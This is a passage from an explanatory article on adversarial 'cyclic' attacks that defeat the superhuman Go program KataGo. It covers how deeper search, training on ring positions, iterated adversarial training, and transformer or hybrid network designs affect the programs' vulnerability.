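Simulating a million visits at every turn would take far too much computation, but simulating a small part of the victim's search may be enough. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against a victim with a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, it had trapped a ring and would have won with correct play, but made a mistake that let the victim escape. When the researchers replayed those five positions, the adversary found the right move in two of them with 10 simulated victim visits, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. Simulating 100 visits adds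 about 60,000 evaluations to each of the adversary's moves, which is few compared with the victim's million.

The victim won those five games only because the adversary failed to finish. Together with the 41 games it lost, this means the victim reached a losing position in at least 46 of the 50 games, or 92%, so searching a million visits per move protected it even less than the adversary's 82% win rate suggests.

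The researchers also tested KataGo on fixed positions, to rule out effects from the adversary's predictions and the victim's tendency to form rings. They took ten games that the older adversary had won against the 2022 network with 1,600 visits. From each game, Pelrine picked a position that was the victim's last chance to win and in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. KataGo then searched these positions with more visits, and the researchers recorded which move it ranked first. They did the same for six positions where the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake.

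| Visits | Ten decisive positions: winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The zeros at 1,600 visits are by design, because the positions come from games that the victim lost with that much search, but the improvement with more search is real. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten decisive positions and five of the six three-move traps. It still failed on the remaining trap with a million visits but solved it with 2.5 million.

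In some games, searching further makes a program choose worse moves, an effect known since the 1980s according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). The adversarial Go positions show little sign of it. In one position KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000, but more search never replaced a winning move with a losing one.

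The fully trained adversary sets much harder traps. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost to it with a million visits, found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and gave KataGo a billion visits there. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments. These positions are probably harder than average, since they come from games KataGo had already lost with a million visits.

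KataGo probably didn't overlook just one move in each case. In the simplified PUCT example, a billion visits to a position are enough to try any move there with a policy probability above about six in a million. A chain of moderately unlikely moves would explain the failure more easily, if the network still evaluates the position after each move as good for KataGo.

### Longer traps for deeper searches

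If chains of moves defeat the search, an adversary that trains against deeper searches should learn to set longer traps. Moves-to-capture measures a trap's length as the number of moves between the victim's last chance to save its group and the capture. The traps that beat victims with 4,096 visits seem to have needed at least three moves.

Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the older adversary against weaker search with 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against search with ten million visits. Captures took an average of 6.36 moves in the first group (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 in the second (standard deviation 2.69). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.0143). Six traps in the first group took only three moves, while none in the second took fewer than five.

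In the example where the policy head gives each attacking move 1%, adding two moves to the sequence, one by each player, makes the search a hundred times longer. A modestly longer sequence could therefore cancel out a very large increase in the victim's visits.

The measure involves some judgment. The researchers counted the fastest possible capture but included any delaying moves the victim played. They also replaced one game that had an unusually complicated triple ko.

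There could also be a selection effect, because short traps are more likely to fail against ten million visits and only wins entered the sample. The researchers think the effect is small, because the adversary still wins most of its games at that level. A rough calculation partly supports them. If trap lengths follow a bell curve and the adversary's losses were exactly its shortest traps, leaving them out would raise the average by a little over one move, which is more than half the gap. But that assumption about the losses is extreme. At a million visits, at least, the adversary lost five of its nine games after the trap had already worked.

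The adversary's training doesn't reward long traps as such. It rewards wins, and against victims that search deeply, short traps stop winning.

### What the tree adds to the weights

KataGo's weights are the same when it finds the saving move after 500,000 visits as they were at 1,600, but its search tree has now reached enough positions where the ring has already been captured. Finding the move is therefore no evidence that the network itself can determine who will win, as the objective reading requires. It does show that the network's error is limited, since the policy head gives the capturing moves at least some probability and the value head evaluates the board well enough after the capture. If the value head were also wrong about those later positions, a longer search would mostly add more wrong values to the average.

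The number of visits needed to solve a position measures how hard it is for a search guided by this particular network. This weakens a possible argument for the objective reading, that a position which defeats a billion visits must be very difficult, so a mistake there is excusable. In the simplified example, five attacking moves at 1% each take billions of visits, even if a person could see the capture at a glance. In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo with 1,600 visits missed a defence that a near-beginner might have found. The five positions that a billion visits didn't solve are weaker evidence that search fails where people find the answer easily, because Wang and colleagues describe the positions from games with high visits as more complex and don't report how people do on them.

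Varying the search doesn't help distinguish the approximate-procedure reading from the pattern reading. Under either reading, the value head could be wrong at every step until the ring is captured, and search would have the same difficulty correcting the error.

Search also affects what the weights learn, because the policy head learns by imitating it. KataGo's deep training searches used 1,500 visits, but even with 5,000, the search found a winning move in only two of the ten decisive positions and in none of the three-move traps. In positions like these, training would teach the policy head to repeat the mistake. Grill and colleagues point out that the training target improves only for moves the search has tried at least once. Finding most of these captures by search alone would take several hundred times as many visits as KataGo's training used.

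## Did training on cyclic positions repair the judgment?

Ordinary self-play seldom produces a large ring, and search rarely finds the capture, so Wu started some of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring was already under attack. This stopped the original cyclic adversary almost completely. But new adversaries, most of them retrained versions of the old one, soon beat the improved networks with slightly different rings.

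### Starting games in the middle of the attack

In mid-December 2022, after Wang and colleagues published an early version of their work, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand. He based them on the adversary's strategy and varied the liberties and eyes, so the network couldn't get them right just by treating every ring as dead. As people online found other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

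KataGo played against itself from the cyclic positions and learned from those games as usual, without labels showing what a ring was or which stones mattered.

Wu had used this remedy before. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that rarely come up otherwise, including some from the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening that early versions misplayed. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, adding positions from this opening eventually corrected the weakness. A network can learn an opening case by case because the same few stones begin it every time, but rings form in the middle of the game, around fights that vary much more.

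A share of 0.08% is close to Wu's upper estimate for how often dangerous rings arise naturally, and the special games start with the fight already under way. KataGo added about 266 million positions to its training data between the start of this measure and the May 2023 network. If 0.08% to 0.3% of them came from the special games, the network trained on roughly 200,000 to 800,000 positions from games that began with a ring. The same calculation gives one to four million by May 2024.

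### The original adversary stops winning

The original cyclic adversary won all its games against the 2022 network without search. Against the May 2023 network without search, it won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%), according to the project's page *Early adversarial training*. When that network used just 32 visits, the adversary won none of 50 games. Since the network did so well without search, the improvement must have been in its weights.

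Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the new networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days (days of computation on a single V100 processor), the adversary won 188 of 400 games, or 47%, against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, or 17.5%, though with so few games the true rate could be between about 7% and 33%.

The retrained adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them near the middle of one side instead of in a corner. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere on the board, so a general correction to how it evaluates rings should work in both places. But the new location also changes the edge, the neighbouring groups and the escape routes, so one of these changes may have caused the failure rather than the location itself.

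### Two more networks, two more rings

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. These had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training on cyclic positions as the May 2023 network, measured by new training data. All the adversaries below used 600 visits a move.

| Victim | Adversary | New training for the adversary | Wins at 4,096 victim visits | Wins with more victim search |
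|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network | Retrained original | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 network | Continuous adversary | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 network | Big adversary | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The continuous adversary was trained further from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. From August to December 2023, the researchers kept replacing its victim with KataGo's latest network as it trained. Almost every ring it captured surrounded the same distinctive arrangement of stones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer kinds of ring that an adversary could exploit, so winning reliably required a narrow kind.

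In one game at 65,536 visits, described on the page *Positional adversarial training*, the December 2023 network had loosely surrounded the adversary's central group by move 98. Its last chance to save this surrounding ring was at move 210, when it could have connected the ring at the point where the adversary played next. The adversary captured the ring only seven moves later, at move 217. The network failed to connect even though it had far more search than it needs to be superhuman.

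Later results are good evidence that KataGo was learning about particular kinds of ring. The continuous adversary kept beating newer KataGo networks over roughly another 900 million training steps, although these networks were still training on other cyclic positions. After Wu added positions from the adversary's own games to the training in February 2024, the adversary won 3% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, down from 65% against the December 2023 network.

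This fall was faster than the original adversary's, which took several hundred million training steps. A network that already had a partly correct representation of rings might learn a new kind more quickly. But the continuous adversary used almost the same arrangement every time, so there was less to learn, and the later networks also had a different internal design.

The big adversary, named for the larger, oblong ring it builds, also started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Its new training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computation that went into the May 2024 network. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped, because they wanted to avoid the heavy computation of training against a victim with more and more visits.

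The big adversary also won games against earlier networks that it had not trained against. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. The weakness to large, oblong rings therefore already existed in December 2023, and a year of training on other rings had not removed it.

Both KataGo networks also lost fewer games than the 2022 network. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the 2022 network even at ten million visits, while the big adversary won 56% at 65,536 visits. Training on cyclic positions probably made attacks less reliable, but the victims' designs also changed, and an adversary trained for longer might have done better.

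### Beating the hardened network by hand

Pelrine also attacked the December 2023 network without computer help, trying to copy the continuous adversary. He failed more than 20 times against the network at 512 visits, even when he built what looked like the right arrangement. He had lost only once in his earlier series on KGS.

To win, he eventually had to disguise his threat to the ring. At move 277 he threatened to cut off and capture a tail of stones that was attached to the ring and worth a lot of points. The same move filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take the tail. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. He then filled another liberty, and the ring was lost. KataGo made the same mistake in that position when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits.

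Pelrine then copied the big adversary and won on his third attempt, with the network at 4,096 visits. At move 142 KataGo gave its ring an eye, which was odd when there were still points to take elsewhere. Pelrine thought the network might have detected some danger, but it then let him wall the ring in. At move 232 it could have forced a local stalemate and gained time to save the ring, but it didn't.

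The 20 failures suggest that the training helped against people who had learned one form of the attack, but it helped much less once Pelrine had a different form to copy. He had also learned from his earlier attempts, so the smaller number of failures doesn't exactly measure the difference between the two attacks.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps KataGo hadn't trained on enough kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this with iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training a victim to withstand the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the improved victim. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

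In the defensive half of each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary's games supplied only about 10% of the training positions, because they gave examples from the victim's turns alone, while self-play games gave examples from both sides. The comparable share in KataGo's own training was a few tenths of a percent. In preliminary tests, shares of at least 20% often weakened the victim's ordinary play, and shares of 5% or less slowed its learning.

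The victim used 300 visits a move in these games and the adversary 600. The two searches took about the same compute, because roughly half the adversary's visits used its own much smaller network. Training stopped when the victim's win rate levelled off, except in the first round. There the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, but the researchers continued for another 47 in the hope of reaching 100%.

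The researchers then resumed training the adversary against the improved victim, again doubling the victim's visits as the adversary's win rate rose. An attack ended when the adversary won often enough or the researchers had used as much computation as they were willing to. The resulting adversary became the victim's opponent in the next round of defence.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits in the attack | The adversary's approach |
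|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small living group inside a ring with an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Smaller, less regular ring nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small inside group cut off from the adversary's territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Much the same, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Little change |
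| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Kos in the inside group, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Four stones in a diamond inside the ring |

All nine adversaries won by capturing rings. They differed in the ring's size and location, and especially in the group inside it. Pelrine, who analysed the games, thought these differences hardly affected how hard the attacks were for a person to answer.

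The researchers played every adversary against every victim. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. The victims quickly reached win rates above 95% at 256 visits but seldom reached 100%, and they remained easy to beat at four visits. Each adversary generally beat the victim it had trained against, at least at low visit counts, as well as earlier victims.

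The victims kept their defences against old attacks because their training data covered the most recent 68 million positions, enough to include the games from every previous round. In contrast, all of the adversaries' data from one round dropped out during the next. Their new attacks still worked on older victims, so each adversary seems to have exploited a weakness that had been there from the start, rather than one the latest defence had created.

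Hardening weakened the victim only slightly in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the ninth victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network and still clearly superhuman.

### Attacks on the ninth victim

The ninth adversary beat the ninth victim in 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and in 42% when it used 65,536. The adversary had trained only against victims using 512 visits or fewer. Across all rounds, training the adversary took 26% as much computation as training the victim. No later victim trained against this adversary, so the researchers don't know how quickly a tenth victim would have learned to stop it.

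The page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one of the adversary's wins at 65,536 visits. The adversary completed its diamond of four stones in the centre at move 39 and let the victim surround it. The victim had closed the ring by move 80. The adversary then let the ring grow and gradually enclosed it from outside. By move 193 the ring was lost, although the adversary didn't capture it until move 231.

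The ninth adversary had been adapted to every previous victim, which may have led it towards similar attacks each time. For an independent test, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against only the ninth victim, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack with rings. The new adversary still learned to do so. They named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones where the victim could capture them on the next move.

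The atari adversary beat the ninth victim in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training the adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the victim's total. It gets the victim to connect its ring with bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the victim can connect by playing on the other, so the joint is normally very secure.

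In one game at 512 visits, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding such a ring while leaving stones for the victim to take. When it then threatened the ring's joints, the victim connected them, and each connection filled one of the ring's own liberties. The connection at move 222 left the whole ring open to capture on the next move. Taking one of the stones the adversary had left would have saved the ring.

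A third attack started from the finished original adversary and took only 211 more GPU-days. This stalling adversary passes on its first few turns, for reasons that aren't clear, and then builds a ring around an inside group, much like the original adversary's. It won 91% of its games against the ninth victim at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096 visits. When it played Black, its attack also depended on a KataGo setting that kept White from ending the game by passing too.

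This result reflects especially poorly on the defence because the attack was similar to the original. The ninth victim had trained against the original adversary in the first round, and those games were still in its training data. If it had learned to recognise when a ring around that sort of group was in danger, different play elsewhere on the board should not have mattered so much. With more search, though, the victim handled the attack well.

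### A concept of the ring or a list of cases?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks don't represent cyclic shapes as a feature that carries over smoothly from one variant to another. By contrast, they think a person who knows how to answer one of these attacks would almost certainly be able to answer the rest. Against the ninth, continuous and big adversaries, for example, the victim could capture the group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring, because that group has few liberties and can't be defended.

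A test called human robustness makes the comparison precise. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person, without knowing what happens next, would reliably and deliberately do much better. Every hardened network fails this test, because even an amateur could make the saving moves. The person does get some help, since being asked to take over suggests that something is wrong.

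Wu interprets the new variants differently. In reply to the 2024 paper, he pointed out that there are an enormous number of kinds of cyclic fight. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it, and each group involved can have a different number of liberties. An adversary stops searching once it finds a kind that works, so which kind it finds is partly a matter of chance.

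The number of different cyclic positions grows quickly as more features vary. If there are three sizes of ring, three kinds of eye, two kinds of connection and three possible states for the inside group, and the ring may or may not be racing an outside group, there are 108 combinations. If the ring, the inside group and one outside group can also each have between two and nine liberties, there are 55,296, not counting kos or differences in location on the board.

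On this account, finding an oblong ring or a diamond of four stones means little by itself. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and professionals who have studied them all their lives still find some difficult. Even if KataGo's judgment of races were excellent, an adversary could probably find a few that it gets wrong.

But Wu agrees that the networks generalise too little. Self-play covers ordinary races well, but he thinks the networks apply what they learn there poorly to rings, leaving many flaws, including in positions that people find simple. A network that counted liberties and eyes correctly on any group wouldn't need separate examples of all 55,296 combinations, so the number matters only if the network is learning at least some of them separately.

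Win rates against adversaries also understate how much the networks learned. An adversary searches for one weakness and then exploits it repeatedly. A network that judged 99% of cyclic positions correctly could therefore lose as often as one that judged half of them correctly, if the adversary could steer it into the remaining 1%. Researchers could measure generalisation directly by training a network on some kinds of ring and testing its evaluations, without search, on kinds left out of the training.

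The grid of win rates contains something close to that test. None of the nine victims trained against the continuous adversary, which was developed separately against KataGo's own networks. Yet from the 2022 network through the fourth victim, each network resisted it better than the one before. Either some of what the victims learned from other rings helped against this one, or they only became better at avoiding rings. The improvement stopped after the fourth round, although the adversaries kept changing their inside groups.

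Transfer in the opposite direction worked better for the attacker. The ninth adversary had never played the December 2023 network before, but it won 66% of their games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Training on Wu's hand-chosen positions therefore left some of the same weaknesses as training against the first eight adversaries, even though the examples were different.

Training on cyclic positions changed the inside of KataGo's network in ways that resembled the effect of breaking a ring. This is another hint, though a weak one, that the network learned something general.

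These results suggest that the networks learned corrections for broad families of rings. They beat the earlier adversaries in thousands of games they had never seen, so they hadn't memorised exact positions. But changing the inside group or the rest of the board often brought the error back, so they hadn't learned a method that works on rings in general.

The objective reading fits these results poorly, because the networks had easy errors to correct and the corrections only partly carried over to other rings. The approximate-procedure reading could still be right if training left the faulty procedure in place and added exceptions to it. Such a network would be hard to distinguish from one that fits the looser pattern reading, in which each stored judgment covers a large family of shapes.

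### What the cost of attack measures

If training had repaired part of the judgment, the remaining errors should be harder to find. Wang and colleagues saw some sign of this in 2023. Their retrained adversary needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the May 2023 network than the original adversary had needed against networks without cyclic training. They thought that with much more training of this kind, finding an attack might eventually require too much computation to be practical.

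In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defending networks. Later adversaries also progressed more slowly. Those in the first two rounds trained successfully up to the stage where the victim used 1,024 visits, but none from the fifth round to the eighth got beyond 64 visits.

Some of this slowdown came from the researchers' choices. They kept the sixth and eighth attacks short. They think they wasted 420 of the fourth round's 1,195 GPU-days by training against an unfinished version of the victim before moving to the final one. The ninth adversary later beat the victims from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds even at 4,096 visits, so those victims had weaknesses that their own adversaries hadn't found.

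The figure of 18 to 1 also compares two different tasks. The victim only has to learn to answer an attack that already exists, while the adversary has to discover a new one. To be secure, the victim would need to withstand every attack that an adversary could find with reasonable effort, so being able to defend against one known attack with little effort doesn't give it the advantage.

At low visits, hardening the network didn't slow the discovery of an attack that beat it. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against the ninth victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the 2022 network. The ninth victim was harder to beat at higher visits. By the end of its training, the atari adversary's progress had stalled, and it won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits.

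An attack that has stopped improving may start again. The original adversary's win rate rose suddenly after a long lull, and Tseng and colleagues could not predict which new adversaries would do the same. The continuous, big and ninth adversaries remained dangerous against victims with 65,536 visits, while the atari and stalling adversaries did not, although all five had trained against victims with at most 1,024.

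The growing difficulty of attacking these networks is therefore modest evidence that the training generalised. The evidence is strongest where the victim searches deeply, perhaps because the traps that remain after the corrections are shorter and a few thousand visits can expose them. The big adversary is the clearest reason not to rely on this evidence, because it needed about a quarter as much new training as the previous two, although its victim had trained on more cyclic positions than theirs.

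### KataGo in late 2026

In 2023, Wu described KataGo as only partially resistant to cyclic attacks, and the results against the May 2024 network support that description. KataGo began releasing networks with a larger and stronger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their modified version of the program couldn't run them without further work.

KataGo's software has changed a good deal since then. The May 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list faster training methods and experimental support for training transformers, but no measure against cyclic attacks. This is little evidence about the networks themselves, which KataGo releases separately and can improve without changing the software. By late 2026, the newest version listed on KataGo's release page *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* was 1.18.1.

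KataGo has also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights at the same number of playouts. It gives no results for cyclic positions. The 2022 network was already superhuman at ordinary fights, so only games against a newly trained adversary would show whether the current networks are safer.

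## Does a different network design remove the weakness?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, and the closed-source programs that lose to cyclic attacks probably do too. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested whether this shared design caused the weakness. They replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer, and the new program still lost most of its games to a retrained adversary. Another network that mixes the two designs handled rings much better than a purely convolutional one, but its developers tested it only against the original adversary.

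### How far information has to travel

Each convolution moves information only one point across the board, so a small network can't combine information from points that are far apart. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of networks from outside the main training run, a six-block network has too few layers to process the whole board at once. With the usual two convolutions per block, information travels about a dozen points, while opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart.

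The 2022 network has 40 blocks, enough for information to cross the board several times, so a short reach can't explain its mistakes. Following a group can take more steps than crossing the board, because the information has to travel along the stones. A single-file group that winds back and forth over the whole board can have 199 stones, with its ends 198 steps apart, but the opposite sides of a 20-stone ring are only ten steps apart. The better reason to suspect convolution is that it makes it easy to pass a running total between neighbours, and that calculation goes wrong on a ring.

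In a transformer layer, each point $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are all lists of numbers. Leaving out a scaling constant, the layer's output at that point is

$$o_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much point $i$ attends to point $j$. It is large when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$, and the two points can be anywhere on the board.

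This makes it possible to trace a group correctly in a few layers. Let $C_t(i,j)$ be 1 if a path of at most $t$ steps connects stones $i$ and $j$ through stones of their own colour, and 0 otherwise. Each stone starts with a list of itself and the stones next to it, which is $C_1$. In the next layer it attends to every stone on its list and merges their lists into its own. Two paths of $t$ steps make one path of up to $2t$ steps, so

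$$C_{2t}(i,j)=\max_k\,\min\bigl(C_t(i,k),\,C_t(k,j)\bigr)$$

The reach doubles with every layer, so eight doublings cover 256 steps, more than enough for the winding group of 199 stones. Loops cause no problems because no stone can be on a list twice.

Liberties work in much the same way. Each empty point can hold a list of all the stones in the groups it touches. Each stone can then attend equally to the empty points that list it, so every liberty counts once, however many routes lead to it.

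A real network wouldn't keep such long lists, and the example shows only that the design allows a correct way to count. Like a convolutional network, a transformer can also look only at neighbouring points and pass on a running total, and self-play training does little to push it towards another method. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

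### A transformer trained from scratch

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs and output heads and put a vision transformer, a design originally meant for images, between them. The transformer divides the board into two-by-two squares and treats each as a single unit, which gives 100 units on a full-size board. The researchers chose the square size and the other settings by comparing how quickly 21 variants learned from KataGo's games, without considering how well the variants judged rings.

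The researchers trained networks of four, eight and finally 16 layers. Each larger network trained first on its predecessors' games, then on games against itself. Training took 563 GPU-days in total, about 3% of the computation that went into the 2022 network. The final transformer had never trained on any of KataGo's games, so it couldn't have copied the error from them.

It needs a lot of search to play well. The researchers estimate its Elo rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3974 with 65,536. The December 2023 KataGo network reaches about the same strength with 64 visits.

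Games against people support the estimate. The transformer played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and peaked at ninth place, ahead of several KataGo programs. Professionals rarely play there, so the researchers also paid two to play the transformer. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won his first game after the transformer misplayed the Flying Dagger, the corner opening that early versions of KataGo also got wrong. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the second game and lost by four points. There were only three games, and Li had only five minutes plus overtime in each of his, but the results fit a program at a strong professional level.

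### The attack still works

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The wins shown on the project's *Vision transformer* page are by 86.5 to 130.5 points.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 409 GPU-days against the transformer, which used up to 2,048 visits. The retrained adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer had 65,536 visits. The extra training alone took nearly three-quarters as much computation as the transformer's own training. But the transformer had very little training by KataGo's standards, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much computation an attack on a fully trained one would need.

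The retrained adversary sets up the ring near the centre and fills most of the board with stones. *Vision transformer* describes one such game in detail. The adversary had formed its central group by move 49, and the transformer completed the ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the group inside, which is how a person would normally defend. The adversary then played in the space left by the capture and formed a new inside group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

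Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He copied the inside group from some of the original adversary's wins and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. It didn't, and he found this attack the easiest of those he reproduced for the study.

The researchers trained a 10-block convolutional network as a control, using similar settings and its own self-play. Training took 121 GPU-days, and the network ended up about as strong as the eight-layer transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network easily, so the adversary wasn't exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers.

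Both networks became vulnerable early in training. Further training made them stronger players but also easier for the original adversary to beat. This counts against the idea that the transformer lost only because it was undertrained, at least for the amount of training the researchers could run. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

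### Was it too shallow?

Sixteen layers may be too few to judge a large ring correctly. If so, the transformer should do better on small boards, where groups are shorter. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer, at 512 visits, still lost to its adversary on boards as small as 13 by 13. The original adversary needed a board of at least 12 by 12 to beat the 2022 network, so the transformer gained little or nothing on small boards.

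The researchers also built a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When they changed one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer's estimate for the complete ring was also about right, at 6.5% for White.

This network shows the same sensitivity to a single stone as KataGo, though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Even a ring around the edge of an 11-by-11 board has only 40 stones, and its most distant stones are 20 steps apart. The doubling scheme would connect them in five layers. Sixteen layers therefore seem enough for at least one correct method, but training may need far more than the minimum to find one. The researchers doubt that a few extra layers would help, though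 they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

The two-by-two-point squares may be another obstacle. A single square can contain stones from several groups, and the network has to represent them separately in one list of numbers. The small-board test doesn't address this, because the squares stay the same size.

### Mixing convolution with attention

Ju and colleagues developed ResTNet, a network that alternates between residual blocks and transformer blocks. Each residual block contains two convolutions, and the transformer blocks treat every point of the board as a separate unit.

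The researchers first looked for a good arrangement of convolutional and transformer blocks on 9-by-9 boards. They trained six-block networks by self-play and matched them against four KataGo networks with two seconds a move. The network with only convolutional blocks won 54.6% of its games, and the one with only transformer blocks won 39.9%. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks and one transformer block followed by the same three again, won 60.8%. A network that began with a transformer block and was mostly convolutional after that won 43.9%. Attention apparently works better in Go once convolutions have picked out the local shapes, so a pure transformer may not be the best test of how much attention can help with rings.

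For 19-by-19 boards, the researchers trained two networks of ten blocks each, one purely convolutional and one with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from human games, which took less computation than self-play. The mixed network played better, winning 60.9% of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one.

| Test | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
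|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting who ends up with the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the original cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The first test used 24 games, published by Wang and colleagues, in which the adversary had led KataGo to form rings. Each network predicted the final owner of each point on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the researchers averaged the squared differences between the predictions and the correct values.

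The mixed network probably judges most of these rings correctly but is still badly wrong about some, rather than being unsure about every stone. If both networks were always certain, each wrong answer would have an error of 4, and their errors would mean that the mixed network was wrong about roughly 27% of the stones and the other network about 65%. Those figures are close to the shares of games that the two networks lost in the second test.

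In the second test, each network took over from KataGo in those 24 games, with the ring already on the board, and had to save it against the original adversary. The researchers played each position 30 times, for 720 games in all. They give a margin of about three percentage points for each result, but the real uncertainty is larger because games from the same position are similar. The drop from 70% to 24% is still too large for chance alone to explain.

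For the third test, the researchers collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games, half of which ended in escape. They froze each network's weights and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal activations whether the stones would escape. They then tested this output on 166,500 other ladders, counting any uncertain prediction as wrong. This method, known as probing, shows whether the information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it to choose a move.

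The ladder result complicates the explanation for the improvement on rings. A ladder zigzags across the board without forming a loop, so it can't be difficult because the network counts around a loop twice. The transformer blocks seem to help with long-range patterns in general, which may also explain their success with rings. That success therefore doesn't confirm that the convolutional network was counting liberties or eyes repeatedly.

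Ju and colleagues also looked at which points the transformer blocks attend to. In one position, part of a block attended only to the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, although they were scattered over the whole board. One would hope to see this in a network that works out which groups are alive, but the researchers chose the example themselves, so it may not be typical.

### Why the two results differ

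The experiments with the vision transformer and the mixed network addressed different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though the first seems to show that attention doesn't help and the second that it helps a lot.

| | Vision transformer | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 16 transformer layers | 7 convolutional and 3 transformer blocks |
| Unit of attention | Two by two points | One point |
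| Training games | Its own self-play | Human games |
| Start of the test games | Empty board | Ring already formed |
| Losses to the original adversary | 2.5% at 512 visits | 23.91% |
| Losses to a retrained adversary | 78% at 65,536 visits | Not tested |

The original adversary's low win rates against the vision transformer and the May 2023 KataGo network did not predict how often it would win after retraining. The mixed network's 23.91% loss rate therefore measures how well it handles 24 particular rings, not how often a determined attacker would beat it. An adversary trained against this network would already have some wins to learn from.

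The comparison between Ju and colleagues' two networks is still informative because both learned from the same games and were tested on the same positions. Adding attention to a convolutional network improved its judgment of these rings. The vision transformer has no such closely matched counterpart, but its comparison with the control network also slightly favors attention.

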